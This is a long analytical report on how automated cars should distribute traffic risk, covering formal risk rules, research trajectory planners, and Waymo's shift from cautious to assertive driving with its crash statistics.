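The table applies five rules to the two passes. Rᵢ is the risk to person i, and Σ sums over everyone the manoeuvre affects. In the last row, rᵢ is person i's responsibility for the danger, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The passenger's responsibility is 0.2 because the car brings the danger to the street, and the cyclist's is 0.

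| Rule | Formula | Close pass | Wide pass | The car passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | smallest Σ Rᵢ | 2.6 | 2.8 | close |
| Priority to the worst off | smallest maximum Rᵢ | 2.4 | 2.0 | wide |
| Equal shares | smallest average of \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| over all pairs | 2.2 | 1.2 | wide |
| Cap on anyone's risk | every Rᵢ at most 2.2 | not allowed | allowed | wide |
| Responsibility | smallest Σ (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ | 2.56 | 2.40 | wide |

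### Arguments about the five rules

Minimising total risk is a utilitarian rule that counts a given risk the same whoever bears it. A fleet that follows it will cause the least harm overall if its risk estimates are right. In Goodall's counterexample, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet does less expected harm, so a car following the rule would always hit that rider, and wearing a helmet would make a person more likely to be hit.

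Like pricing every outcome in money, adding up risks can put deaths on the same scale as minor inconveniences. A Google patent that Goodall reproduces describes a car stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. It scores each risk of moving over for a better look by multiplying the risk's magnitude by its probability. In the patent's example figures, hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, which gives 1 point. Losing one camera's information has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 per cent, which also gives 1 point.

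Giving priority to the worst off keeps the cyclist from carrying a heavy risk just to lower the total slightly. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed it for the basic institutions of a society. When applied to single manoeuvres, it ignores how many people carry a risk just below the largest one. If the oncoming car held four people, and the wide pass gave each of them a risk of 2.0 while the close pass gave them none, the total risk would be 10.8 for the wide pass and 2.6 for the close pass. The car would still pass wide, because nobody's risk would then exceed 2.0.

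Strictly ranking what a car should avoid hitting has a related fault. Goodall describes a proposed system that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. If a crash with another vehicle were likely, such a car might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding it, even though braking would make the crash much less severe.

The equal-shares rule reflects the idea that everyone has the same claim to protection. On its own, it has absurd results. It would rank a manoeuvre that gave the cyclist and the passenger a risk of 5.0 each above both passes, because their risks would be equal, even though each of them would be worse off. A designer can use the rule only alongside one that counts the size of the risks.

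A cap protects each person from serious danger, even when that danger would be convenient for others. It also requires someone to state the acceptable risk as a number, whereas the crash penalties in published reward functions set a tolerance for risk that their designers mostly never calculated. But risks below the cap can add up to a large total, which only a limit on the whole fleet would prevent. If fifty automated cars pass a cyclist on the way to work, each imposing a risk of 2.1 per million, the cyclist bears a risk of 105 per million every morning, even though every car respects the cap of 2.2.

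The responsibility rule gives greater weight to people who did not create the danger. Besides being fair, it may deter pedestrians from taking advantage of cars that always stop. Even a small discount can change a close case, since discounting the passenger's risk by more than about 11 per cent makes the car pass wide. But responsibility is hard to judge. Geisslinger and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Kauppinen, contrast a pedestrian who runs into the street carelessly with one who is running for their life, and the car detects the same movement in both cases.

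Designers can also compromise between minimizing total risk and protecting the worst-off person. Goodall suggests that the value of a life in these calculations should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Squaring each risk before adding them up is a simple way to apply a similar idea to small risks. The close pass then scores 5.80 and the wide pass 4.64, so the car passes wide. With four people in the oncoming car, the wide pass scores 20.64 and the car passes close. This seems better than either simple rule, because it protects someone who carries a concentrated risk and still takes into account how many people are at risk. However, someone must choose how steeply the weight should rise with risk, and facts about traffic can't determine that choice.

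### A planner that combines the rules

Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, built versions of all five rules into one planning program. At every time step, the program generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each path creates for each road user. It sets aside paths that exceed the cap, unless no others are left, and gives each remaining path a penalty score. The car starts along the path with the lowest score, then the program plans again.

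To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where other road users will go, as a spread of positions around the likeliest one. The severity depends largely on how much the collision would change each party's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, where m is mass:

change in A's speed = relative speed × m_B / (m_A + m_B)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kg together, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The software converts each change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1, using American crash records and treating people inside and outside vehicles separately. It ignores age, sex and damage to property.

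For paths within the cap, the cost covers risk, comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the cap, the software drops comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost alone:

risk cost = w_B × (average risk − discount for responsibility) + w_E × average inequality + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ

Here the w's are weights, and γ is a number of at least 1 that shrinks the last term. Unlike the priority rule in the table, that term leaves out probability. In the invented case, the worst collision has a severity of 0.6 in the close pass and 0.8 in the wide one, so this version of priority to the worst off favours the close pass. The last term can also outweigh the others, because harms are in the tenths and everyday risks in the millionths. With equal weights and no discount for responsibility, the car would pass wide only if γ were above about 62.

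The published formula divides total risk, but not the discount, by the number of road users. With ten road users, the cost would fall as a person's risk rose if that person's responsibility were above 0.1. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the cost to rise, and dividing the discount as well would fix this.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the combined planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which counted only the automated car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Judged by the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, both planners that counted risk made every group safer than the standard one did. The combined planner left the car with about the same risk as the selfish planner did, and pedestrians and cyclists with significantly less. The simulated collisions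 give weaker support for this benefit, because pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under the combined and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk estimates.

Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than people in cars, because the same collision injures them more. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the European Commission's 2020 expert report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, calls for these vulnerable road users to be protected to a similar level as other people. It also treats crash dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management and holds that no single principle is enough for distributing risk. Giving everyone's risk equal weight will not produce similar protection when only some people have a car body around them. To meet the report's demand,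 a designer would have to give a cyclist's risk extra weight or limit it separately.

The planner applies its risk cap unevenly. For the car's occupants, the software combines the risks from all nearby road users before comparing them with the cap. For everyone else, it counts only the risk from this one car, because it has too little information about the other dangers they face. The cap therefore doesn't limit the total risk to a cyclist whom cars pass fifty times on the way to work.

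Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise their objection as saying that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. The cyclist case supports this. When the principles conflict, the weights determine which trajectory the planner chooses, and adding the terms together gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example and proposed no value for the cap. Geisslinger later derived weights from a survey in a dissertation.

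### Risk from the other person's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the Munich planner uses only the automated car's own estimates. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may correctly estimate that the gap is safe, but the other driver could not predict the manoeuvre and has less chance to react well. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore estimate the risk twice, once from the car's information about the other road user and once from what that road user could predict about the car.

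In 683 simulated scenarios, planners minimised the risk from the car's perspective, from the other road users' perspectives, or the average of the two. The planner that used the average exposed the car to 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than the one that minimised risk only from the car's perspective, and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The average distance the car covered changed by less than 2 per cent either way. The car merged promptly into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise waited for a larger one.

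The planner that considered only other people's perspectives had the worst overall results. It put the car at significant risk and did not consistently protect others much better than the planner that averaged both perspectives. This counts against a car that ignores its passengers' safety. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested only an even split between the perspectives, so their results don't show what the best balance is. They also set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car, because models of this are still at an early stage.

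In both the Munich and the Tolksdorf simulations, other road users moved the same way whatever the automated car did. A simulated cyclist would not wobble when the car came close, and a simulated pedestrian would not learn that the car always stops. For this reason, Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility rule out of their tests, so its effect on people's behaviour remains a conjecture.

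### A car that learns under a limit on risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used reinforcement learning instead of comparing paths by formula. Their system, EthicAR, keeps ordinary driving and ethical risk apart. The reward covers speed, progress, smoothness and crashes, with the same points for arrivals and collisions as one of the lenient functions described earlier. A separate cost covers the risk to everyone, and training looks for the policy that gives

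the highest expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

The cost gives equal weight to the Munich terms for average risk, inequality and greatest harm. It includes no discount for responsibility and no cap on any one person's risk. The limit applies to the expected cost of a drive, so a policy can stay within it and still expose someone to high risk on a few drives.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic and tested it on 75 new ones. With the strictest limit, the average risk score for other road users was 0.071 when the limit covered their risk as well as the car's, and 0.099 when it covered only the car's. A simpler system with no risk limit scored 0.398. The car's own scores were 0.029, 0.041 and 0.082 in the same order, so the car was also safer when the limit included the risk to others. With the loosest limit, however, the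 car's own risk was lower when the limit covered only that risk.

Most of the reduction in risk to other people came from including any risk in the cost function, even if only the car's own. Across the three limits that Li and Okhrin tried, the selfish version achieved between 78 and 93 per cent of the ethical version's reduction in risk to others. A car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids many collisions that would hurt others. The remaining difference between the versions is uncertain, because scores varied widely between scenarios. It also depends on the learning method. When Li and Okhrin removed the part of the network that retains information from earlier moments, the ethical version put others at more risk than the selfish one at all three limits. Including everyone's risk in the cost function therefore does not guarantee that the trained car will protect them.

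In one test scenario, which closely resembles the invented case, the car followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The system without a risk cost tried to overtake and left an uncomfortably small gap. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist and kept the risk to others low throughout. The invented case compared only a close pass and a wide pass, but waiting may be safer for both people than either.

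Li and Okhrin assumed that the car perceives its surroundings reliably. To estimate the risk to cyclists and pedestrians, they used the paths those people actually took in the recordings, with some random variation. On a real street, the car would have to predict their paths. Li and Okhrin also evaluated the car with the same risk formula they used to train it, so the scores show that the car learned to satisfy the formula but would not reveal a mistake in the formula itself.

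### Learning the balance from human judgements

One way to avoid choosing weights by hand is to learn from people's moral judgements. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this for crashes that braking alone cannot prevent. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a car keeps straight on, swerves left or swerves right. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of choices and picked the more ethical one. Mbrice and colleagues fitted a reward model to these choices with the formula

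probability of preferring A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

The function σ converts any difference between scores into a probability, which is one half when the scores are equal. This model's score made up 70 per cent of the weight in the reward that trained the car, and fixed safety terms made up the rest.

Mbrice and colleagues found that the car chose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties in 42.5 per cent of test scenarios, compared with a peak of 90.3 per cent when they trained it without the human judgements. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice more than saving the most people, and that the software learned this preference accurately.

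The results support a weaker conclusion. Swerving left caused the fewest casualties in half of the 200 scenarios, but the car trained on human judgements never swerved left. A car that always did so would have scored about 50 per cent. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' choices, which is hard to reconcile with faithful learning. The 90.3 per cent cannot be a simple share of the 40 test scenarios, since 36 correct choices make 90 per cent and 37 make 92.5. The two figures may therefore not be comparable. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general.

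They also trained a version they call Kantian, in which the right action is always to keep going straight. It learned to do so, which they treat only as a check that the software worked. Kant's ban on using people merely as a means does not obviously require a car to keep going straight when it will hit someone.

The larger limitation for everyday driving is that the scenarios involve casualties rather than small probabilities of harm. The car makes a single choice in each written scenario, and Mbrice and colleagues ran no driving simulation. Their experiment doesn't show how people would weigh a cyclist's risk of 2.4 in a million against a passenger's 2.0.

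### Should passengers carry more of the risk?

Passengers chose to take the trip and benefit from it, which seems a good reason for them to bear more of its risk than bystanders do. They are also riding in the car that makes the street dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles, so they assign every motorised road user a small responsibility, however well it drives.

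Geisslinger's dissertation cites research in which people agreed that automated cars should minimise overall risk but tended to prefer a car that put their own safety first. A manufacturer therefore has a commercial reason to protect its customers by imposing more risk on cyclists, who do not buy the car.

The argument that passengers should bear more of the risk is weaker where it relies on their consent. A passenger may be a child, or someone who cannot drive and has to get to hospital, and few passengers could know how their car distributes risk. The cyclist also chose to ride in traffic, although choosing to use a road does not mean agreeing to whatever other people do on it.

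The case is stronger when it rests on reciprocity, which philosophers often use to explain why anyone may endanger others at all. Two drivers may expose each other to the ordinary risks of driving because each gains from being allowed to drive and each imposes about as much risk as the other. This reciprocity is missing between a cyclist and a car. In the collision worked out above, the cyclist's speed changed almost 17 times as much as the car's. The cyclist gets much less out of the arrangement than a driver does, and leaving more room when passing is one way to make it fairer.

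Defenders of passengers reply that a car's maker and operator owe them special care. Passengers in a driverless car can't brake or steer, and they have trusted a company with their lives, much as they would trust an airline. This duty is real and explains why the company should spend money on airbags and maintenance for them, but it is a poor reason to make other people less safe. A bus driver owes passengers a safe ride but may not force a cyclist into the kerb to spare them a smaller danger. The duty does rule out treating passengers' safety as worthless, so the discount on their risk should be modest. In the cyclist case, a modest discount is enough to make the car pass wide.

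Special care also applies to less of ordinary driving than it might seem to, because passengers there mostly stand to lose time. If the car stays behind the cyclist until the oncoming lane is clear, its passenger avoids the risk of a head-on collision and the cyclist avoids a close pass. The passenger and the people in the cars behind arrive a little later, and a driver behind may lose patience and overtake the whole line.

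## What do cautious and assertive driving cost other people?

For years Waymo's driverless cars were known for their caution. When one reached a four-way stop at the same moment as another car, it always let the other driver go first, Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalls in the KRWG radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*. This caution delayed people. One San Francisco passenger sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture, and for a long time she would not take a Waymo downtown. In 2025 Waymo made its cars more assertive. They drove about 175 million miles in the year to June 2026, so there is now some evidence about both styles.

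### Waymo's change of style

The change became public in June 2025. SFist, summarising a report in the San Francisco Chronicle, described cars that began to roll at a crosswalk once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, said that engineers wanted the cars to be less frustrating and to get people where they were going sooner. He also argued that an assertive driver is "more predictable" to other people, and claimed that the new behaviour had made the cars safer, though SFist had not seen the data behind that claim.

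In December Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product director, explained more fully in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and could not otherwise have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. People cross the double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, for example, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

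A driver in a San Francisco tunnel watched two Waymos zigzag between lanes ahead of her. Another Waymo startled Marc Schreiber when it started to accelerate just after he had walked past the front of it in a crosswalk. At a wide four-way stop, Bindley reports, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. In 2026 a Los Angeles Times columnist was riding in a Waymo when it nudged into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left, and other drivers gave it nasty looks. That turn looks more like aggression than assertiveness, because it worked only if somebody else gave way.

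Margines's argument about predictability is partly right. Drivers expect the car ahead to move when the road is clear, and a car that hesitates there surprises them. But the old cars were predictable at a four-way stop because they always yielded, and a lane change without a signal is hard to predict whether the car drives cautiously or assertively. People's predictions depend on what they have learned to expect, so a fleet that changes how it drives through a software update will surprise some of them, at least for a while.

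By late 2026 the complaints had become more serious. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes police cars weaving across a California highway to slow traffic for workers ahead, and a Waymo that tried to pass them on the left until they blocked it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo then stopped all freeway trips and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It lists 11 incidents in closed lanes during October and November, none with a collision or injury. California's motor vehicle department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Nothing in these accounts ties the incidents to the change in driving style. A car that fails to recognise a rolling roadblock may treat the gap beside it as an open lane. A timid car could make the same mistake, though it would probably act on it more slowly.

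### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with people driving in the same places. Its researchers take police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where the cars operate, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also scale up the human injury figures, because people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. The comparison is then simple:

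expected crashes = human crashes per mile × Waymo's miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. Human drivers, at a rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, would have had about 1,020 such crashes over that distance. According to Waymo's figures, which count crashes regardless of fault, the cars had about 183, or 82 per cent fewer. Without the researchers' correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

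The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. Rear-end crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

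Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, using Waymo's first 56.7 million miles in a paper for the company. The reduction in injury crashes was then 79 per cent, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over about 25 million miles, it found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent.

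The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes met, or might have met, that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 81 per cent for injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, though, the overall reduction was only 35 per cent, and Waymo's advantage there seems to be smaller for minor crashes than for injury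 crashes.

The human figures in these comparisons include drunk and distracted drivers, who cause more than their share of crashes, so none of the comparisons is with a careful, sober driver. Empty cars also make the injury rate look better, because there may be nobody inside to hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that 52 per cent of crashes in driverless operation across all American operators happened with no passenger aboard. Empty cars affect the airbag figures less, since airbags fire in an empty Waymo too, and crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82 per cent.

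### Before and after the change

The IIHS data end in 2024, and Swiss Re's 25 million miles also predate the change, so the independent evidence is about the polite cars. Waymo's own figures run later, but the company mostly pools all software releases because smaller samples give less certain results. Total crash counts are also a poor guide to the change, because the federal government loosened its reporting rule in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), and companies can now leave out more minor scrapes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents with injury or damage fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025 across all American operators. Some of that fall may come from the new rule.

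Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, which allows a rough comparison for these crashes. Waymo published the same totals up to December 2025, when its cars had covered 170.7 million miles. Subtracting them from the June 2026 totals gives the totals for the first half of 2026, when the assertive style was well established.

| Type of crash | To December 2025, per 100 million miles | January to June 2026, per 100 million miles | Reduction against human drivers, earlier and later |
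|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 71 | 61 | 82%, 83% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 28 | 32 | 83%, 80% |
| Front-to-rear, with injury | 33 | 31 | 44%, 54% |
| Pedestrian injured | 2.9 | 2.0 | 92%, 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 4.1 | 2.0 | 85%, 89% |
| Secondary crash, with injury | 6.4 | 11.9 | 69%, 40% |

Injury crashes became slightly rarer and airbag crashes slightly more common, but chance could easily account for both changes. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision, nearly doubled per mile. However, the later figure is based on 12 crashes, and the largest change among several small categories is often due to chance. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are based on two crashes each. Four crashes in 100 million miles are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about one to ten over that distance.

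The earlier column also mixes the two styles. The total was 96 million miles at the end of June 2025, according to EVMagz, so about 75 million of the 170.7 million came after the first reports of assertive driving. The 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed paper are a cleaner baseline. Over those miles, crashes were down by 92 per cent with pedestrians and 82 per cent with cyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reductions for early 2026 are at least as large.

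So there is no sign that assertiveness led to more injuries, and a large increase would probably have shown up in the total. But this does not establish Margines's stronger claim that assertiveness made the cars safer, because Waymo also changed its software in other ways, added Atlanta to the totals, and drove a different mix of streets. In San Francisco, the expected human injury rate fell from 7.47 to 6.71 per million miles between the two releases, which suggests that more of the driving there took place in safer areas. To isolate the effect of driving style, Waymo would have to run both versions on the same streets in the same months and publish the results. It controls the software on every car, so it could do this more easily than almost anyone who studies human drivers.

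### What caution costs

People often worry that other drivers will run into the back of cautious cars. Jang looked at rear-end crashes serious enough to involve a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Human-driven cars strike another car in these crashes as often as they are struck, but driverless cars were struck about eight times for each time they struck another car.

Abrupt braking could explain part of this ratio, because a car that stops for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Jang finds no sign of that in the data. Driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, against 65 per cent for human-driven cars. This is weak reassurance, because a car that brakes abruptly may well be hit while it is still slowing down. A lower share of stationary cars therefore fits the abrupt-braking explanation at least as well.

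Crash rates per mile are more informative. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into them 40 per cent less often. The cars drove politely and hesitantly in those years, and smoother cars might have done even better. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road, before another vehicle hit it from behind. In a different case, a cyclist who entered a crosswalk against a red light struck a Waymo that had stopped there for no clear reason. The cyclist might have missed the car if it had kept moving.

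Hard braking also hurts people inside the car. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries across three cities in 2025, largely from aggressive braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One Phoenix driver was off work for over 150 days after the car braked without explanation, and there were at least two more cases of hard braking for no clear reason.

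Needless stops result from how a designer weighs two mistakes against each other. Suppose a reward function makes hitting an obstacle 1,000 times as bad as braking hard for nothing. The car will then brake whenever the chance of a real obstacle is above about one in 1,000, and nearly all the stops close to that threshold will be needless. This may still be the right choice if the obstacle could be a child. But the penalty for a needless stop should include the passenger's whiplash and the danger to the driver behind. If the designer leaves these out, the car will brake too readily even if safety is all that matters.

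Waiting has a cost that grows quickly as streets get busier. Take the left turn described earlier, and suppose oncoming cars arrive at random, on average h seconds apart. A car that insists on a gap of g seconds will wait, on average,

h × (e^(g/h) − 1) − g seconds

If an oncoming car arrives every six seconds on average, a driver who accepts a seven-second gap waits about 6 seconds, and one who insists on twelve seconds waits about 26. With a car every four seconds, those waits rise to about 12 and 64 seconds. Everyone queueing behind waits too. The formula ignores traffic lights and drivers who slow down to let somebody in, but it shows why a margin that is harmless in a quiet suburb can block a street in central San Francisco. Ludwick's point about scale is sound to that extent, though it also suits Waymo's financial interests, because the company earns more when its cars finish their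 trips sooner.

The worst blockages probably have causes other than caution. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection before she called the police. In the Chinese city of Wuhan, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. A car that sits through green lights for 50 minutes is stuck rather than careful, and a higher weight on progress may not free it. The introduction to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes such trouble to situations that the cars "have no script to handle", which more experience or better remote help might fix.

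The reason a car has stopped hardly matters to emergency services. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. If a stopped car delays an ambulance without a collision, the patient may be worse off, but the crash rate does not include the delay. A full account of the harm caution does would need records of how long each delay lasted and whether the car could have moved.

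### What assertiveness costs

Crash counts also miss most of the harm from assertive driving. They don't include Schreiber's fright in the crosswalk, or the near miss of a cyclist quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), who said a Waymo "would have taken me out" if he had been less alert. If the cars frightened somebody once every 1,000 miles, they would have caused about 100,000 frights in the first half of 2026, alongside four injury crashes with pedestrians or cyclists. Nobody can work out the true number of frights from the crash data, which would look the same if that number were ten times higher.

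A reasonable reply is that people frighten each other in traffic all the time, and a fleet that injures far fewer pedestrians is arguably better for the people around it, even if some of its passes feel close. This argument works if the Waymo replaces an average human driver. It is weaker as a defence of the change in driving style, because the alternative was a more cautious Waymo that also had an excellent safety record. Other people may also be responsible for some of the safety. If a cyclist avoids a collision by being alert, the pass still counts as safe driving by the car in the crash data.

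Repeated close passes might also lead people to stop cycling on a street. If a parent stops letting a child cycle to school after a few of them, the child loses the ride, and a cyclist crash on that street also becomes less likely. Crashes per mile of driving would then fall even though the cars were driving no more safely. This is a conjecture about automated cars, and testing it would require counting cyclists as well as crashes.

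A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how much can depend on a small difference in driving style. A nine-year-old ran into the street outside an elementary school during morning drop-off, and a Waymo hit the child at low speed. The child was not seriously injured. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to 6 before the impact, and that a person could not have slowed down as quickly. Understanding AI raises the question of whether the car should already have been going more slowly.

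The arithmetic supports the question. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. The distance in which this car slowed from 17 to 6 would have been enough to stop it completely from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 miles per hour

If the child had appeared at the same distance ahead, a car going about one mile per hour slower could have stopped just short. The published speeds are rounded and the braking was probably not perfectly steady, so the reduction needed may have been somewhat larger. Driving the last 200 metres before the school at 16 miles per hour instead of 17 adds only one or two seconds. Waymo's defence is about how well the car reacted, and it may be right about that. But a car's speed past a school at drop-off is a matter of driving style, which engineers decide before any child appears.

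### What riders want

Passengers tend to praise the new style when it helps them get where they are going. Jennifer Jeffries, the woman who got stuck behind the furniture, had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos by the time Bindley interviewed her. She now happily takes them downtown and thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, but she says they pass closer to other cars than a person would, close enough to alarm her. Another San Franciscan, Cossette Drossler, does not want to sit behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but she does not entirely trust the cars to judge when it would be safe not to.

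Axios's readers liked calm rides. One praised a first ride with "no drama and no surprises", and another had expected to panic on the highway but felt safe. Riders may well want a smooth ride and quick progress through traffic, and a smooth, close pass of a cyclist gives them both.

These few people chose to ride and to talk about it, so their opinions tell us little about what the public would choose. They are also judging as passengers, who get the benefits. Jeffries notices the minutes she saves. The Los Angeles columnist recognized that her car's left turn was "a real jerk move", but excused herself because the robot had made it. A company that tunes its cars using rider feedback will hear from both of them, but it will hear from Schreiber only if he complains afterwards.

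## Should automated cars drive less aggressively than human drivers?

Human drivers tailgate, push into short gaps and roll up to people on crossings, and a company that builds an automated car has to decide whether its car should do the same. The case for making automated cars less aggressive than people has four premises:

1. Aggressive driving puts risk or pressure on people who have not agreed to it.
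2. The usual excuses for human aggression, such as hurry, anger and misjudgement, do not apply to software.
3. A company repeats one setting across its whole fleet.
4. A company that can build a car that drives better than people do ought to build it.

### Objections to the four premises

Everyone who drives puts other people at some risk. Himmelreich points out in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* that a car going faster than walking pace cannot avoid hitting a child who runs out at the last second. One could therefore object that people already accept risk from one another in traffic, and that an aggressive car adds only a little more. But a driver who accepts that other cars will turn across her path has not agreed to brake for them. The objection is stronger in a city where everybody pushes in, because a driver who loses her turn at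 one junction takes somebody else's at the next. This reciprocity leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, who can rarely force a car to give way.

Software lacks the excuses human drivers have, but that alone doesn't show it should drive differently, because an excuse makes a person less blameworthy for a bad act without making the act any better. The reason to hold software to a stricter standard is that people tolerate some aggression from each other because nobody keeps their temper or judges a gap correctly every time. An engineer who sets the shortest gap a car will accept has months to reconsider and needs no such tolerance. Software also misjudges gaps, but uncertainty about an oncoming vehicle's speed is a reason to wait for a longer one. A passenger's hurry is harder to dismiss. Being in labour might justify some pressure on other drivers, though being late for lunch would not, and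 a company could make special provision for emergencies.

Himmelreich writes of fleets that "Algorithms become policy." Human aggression adds up too. If 10,000 people each take a short gap today, oncoming drivers have to brake as often as they would for 10,000 automated cars, and belonging to a large fleet doesn't make any single turn worse. But a company can prevent the harm by making all its cars more patient with one software update, and nobody can do that for 10,000 people. Uniformity also matters to anyone who walks slowly. At a busy crossing they will probably meet a patient human driver before long, but every car in an impatient fleet will behave the same way. A fleet can also be too cautious, and one that hesitates at every junction delays everyone behind it. The choice of setting therefore matters more when it controls a whole fleet, but this doesn't show which setting is right.

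The last premise is plausible only when doing better requires little sacrifice compared with the harm it prevents, because nobody has to do everything as well as possible. A car limited to walking pace would be safer than any car now on the road, but no one thinks companies must build it. Nyholm and Smids (2018), in *Automated cars meet human drivers*, make a related argument about people. They argue that if automated driving proves much safer, people must either switch to it or take extra precautions when driving themselves, because ignoring the safer option would be irresponsible. Similarly, if a developer can choose between two settings, and the gentler one prevents injuries but adds a few seconds to passengers' trips, the developer can't justify the more aggressive one by pointing out that it is still safer than the average driver.

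Some improvements on human driving would not make trips longer. Himmelreich cites research from Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white ones before they could cross, and black pedestrians waited a third longer. An automated car could yield as often as people do but more fairly, by yielding to everyone on the same terms.

### The case for driving as people do

Drivers rely on one another to behave in familiar ways. Nyholm and Smids describe automated cars as optimisers that follow traffic rules strictly, whereas people drive just well enough to get where they are going and bend the rules as they do. A human driver behind an automated car may expect it to move off when it will keep waiting. Nyholm and Smids think that people in traffic that mixes automated cars with human road users will need two sets of expectations, and that this is a heavy mental load. The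 load may be lighter than they suggest, because drivers already expect different things from a bus, a learner and a taxi.

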